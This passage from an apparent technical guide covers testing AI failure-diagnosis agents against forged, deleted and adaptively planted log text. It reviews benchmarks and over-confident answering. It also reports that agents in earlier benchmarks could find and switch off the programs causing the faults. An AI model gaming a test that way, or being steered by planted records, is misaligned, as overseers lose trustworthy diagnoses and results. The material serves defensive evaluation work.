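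Stronger models also settle on one explanation early. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 problems in a live test system, with and without brief, unrelated disturbances such as a program crashing and restarting. The table shows how often each agent found the right cause.

| Agent and model | Without disturbances | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% |
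| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% |

All the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause and dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that an agent working on OpenRCA's recorded failures also tended to choose the first anomaly and often left files unread.

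The disturbances in SREGym were random. An adversary could choose a disturbance that resembles a likely cause and place it where the agent looks first, which would probably do more damage.

### Answering when the evidence fits two causes

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested whether models report insufficient evidence when they can't tell the remaining causes apart. It used failures in automated workflows, in which one step picks the wrong record and the error shows up several steps later. Zhu and Pu created pairs of failures that began at different steps, then hid selected fields until both members of a pair looked identical to the model. Any answer that named a single origin was therefore unsupported, even if it was right.

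The models had instructions to report insufficient evidence in such cases. A stricter version required them to rule out the other possible origins before naming one. The table gives the share of impossible cases in which each model named an origin and the share of answerable cases in which it declined to answer.

| Model | Unsupported answers: standard, strict | Needless abstentions: standard, strict |
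|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5%, 0% | 0%, 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4%, 13.9% | 24.3%, 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5%, 38.9% | 3.5%, 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |

These results come from cases where plenty of detail remained. When the researchers left very little detail, no model gave an unsupported answer. The extra detail couldn't identify the origin, but it seems to have made the models more likely to name one. A forger could exploit this by adding plausible detail that is irrelevant to the cause.

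Claude Opus 5 can avoid unsupported answers without declining answerable questions. Engineers can't assume that their own model will do the same, because the instructions given to Claude Opus 5 had no effect on two of the five models tested.

### What current benchmarks leave out

None of the current root-cause benchmarks described here appears to include telemetry forged to mislead the agent. SREGym adds random disturbances, and TelemetrySuffBench removes fields. OpenRCA uses recorded failures, and its successor OpenRCA 2.0 adds the causal path from each fault to its symptoms. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on log analysis with language models and emphasizes a different problem, keeping results reliable when log formats change or events are rare.

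*APTInvestBench* (2026) comes closer because it has agents investigate the same intrusions with different sets of logs. When the agents had logs only from individual machines, their average coverage of the attackers' actions fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But they no longer cited enough evidence for 35.5 percent of the actions they had covered before, when that evidence was still available. Losses on some actions and gains on others nearly cancelled out, so testers should compare results case by case as well as on average.

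Researchers, including Pasquini and colleagues, have planted false records to test particular attacks and defenses, and the tests of HunterAgent also included false records. Each team used its own setup, so the results are hard to compare. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) calls for a shared benchmark of planted text in digital investigations.

### Four conditions for a test

A team that wants to know whether its agent can diagnose failures under attack will therefore probably have to build its own test. The test should include at least four conditions, shown here for the checkout.

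| Condition | What happened | Correct finding |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The certificate has expired, and all the records are genuine. | Expired certificate |
| Forged | The switch is failing, and a customer has planted a line about the certificate. | Failing switch and a planted line |
| Deleted | The certificate has expired, and an intruder has removed the log line about it. | Expired certificate if the agent can read it, otherwise insufficient evidence |
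| Adaptive | The attacker knows how the agent works and rewrites the planted text after each failed attempt. | The real cause |

Unless a test includes attackers who adapt to the defense, it may show only that the defense stops the attacks its designers thought of. Testers should state what the attacker knows, which records the attacker can write and how many attempts the attacker gets, because an attack success rate means little without these details.

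The agent must not be able to see the programs that run the test. Clark and colleagues point out that in two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent could find the programs causing the faults and switch them off. A visible program that plants log lines would also give away the answer.

### Matched true and false records

If every suspicious record in a test is false, an agent can get a perfect score by rejecting them all. The team should therefore pair each planted line with a genuine line in exactly the same words. An agent that believes every line, or rejects every line, will then score 50 percent. To do better, an agent has to look for evidence outside the line, such as the certificate or the delivery notes.

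The testers can also adapt the swap that Zhang and colleagues used, keeping the words of the log line and changing only who could have written it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a customer forged the line in one version, and nobody could have forged it in the other. With the priors used for the checkout, the probability of an expired certificate should be 43 percent in the first version and 96 percent in the second. An agent that gives 96 percent both times is ignoring authorship, while one that gives 43 percent both times is treating everything as equally suspect.

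Some pairs of test cases should be impossible to tell apart with the available evidence, as in TelemetrySuffBench. The correct answer for both cases is that the evidence is insufficient.

### Reporting accuracy, calibration and abstention together

An agent can look good on any one of these measures by doing badly on another. Suppose one agent declines to answer 40 of 100 cases and gets 57 of the other 60 right, which is 95 percent of the cases it answers. A second agent answers all 100 and gets 80 right.

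Which agent is better depends on how much time is lost to wrong diagnoses and to abstentions. If a wrong diagnosis loses nine hours of orders and an abstention loses one, the first agent loses 3 × 9 + 40 = 67 hours and the second loses 20 × 9 = 180. If a wrong diagnosis loses only two hours, the first agent loses 46 hours and the second loses 40. A team can make this comparison with its own figures only if testers report both accuracy and the rate of abstention. Testers should also separately count abstentions in cases where the evidence was sufficient.

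For calibration, the testers should report a separate Brier score for each of the four conditions.

Tests should also check whether the agent had good reasons for its diagnosis. *DataTrace* (2026) reports a finding from OpenRCA 2.0 that a large share of correct identifications had no grounding in the evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) scores whether an agent collected the evidence that a diagnosis requires, as well as whether it named the right cause. A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct. In SREGym, agents with a wrong diagnosis still fixed the problem in 22 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the agent and whether there were disturbances.

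### What it means if no attack succeeds

Suppose a team runs 180 attacks on its agent, as many as in the main experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

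(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 180 runs the limit is 3/180, or about 1.7 percent. To lower it to 0.1 percent, the team would need about 3,000 runs without a success.

An attack success rate of 1.7 percent may be too high if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. Someone who tries 100 times at that rate has about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

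The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 180 runs consist of 36 different attacks repeated five times each, and the agent always responds to the same attack in the same way, the team has only 36 results, and the limit is about 8 percent. The team could lower it by trying more kinds of attack, but not by repeating the same ones. The limit also applies only to attacks drawn from the same mix as those in the test, and a real attacker can invent new ones.
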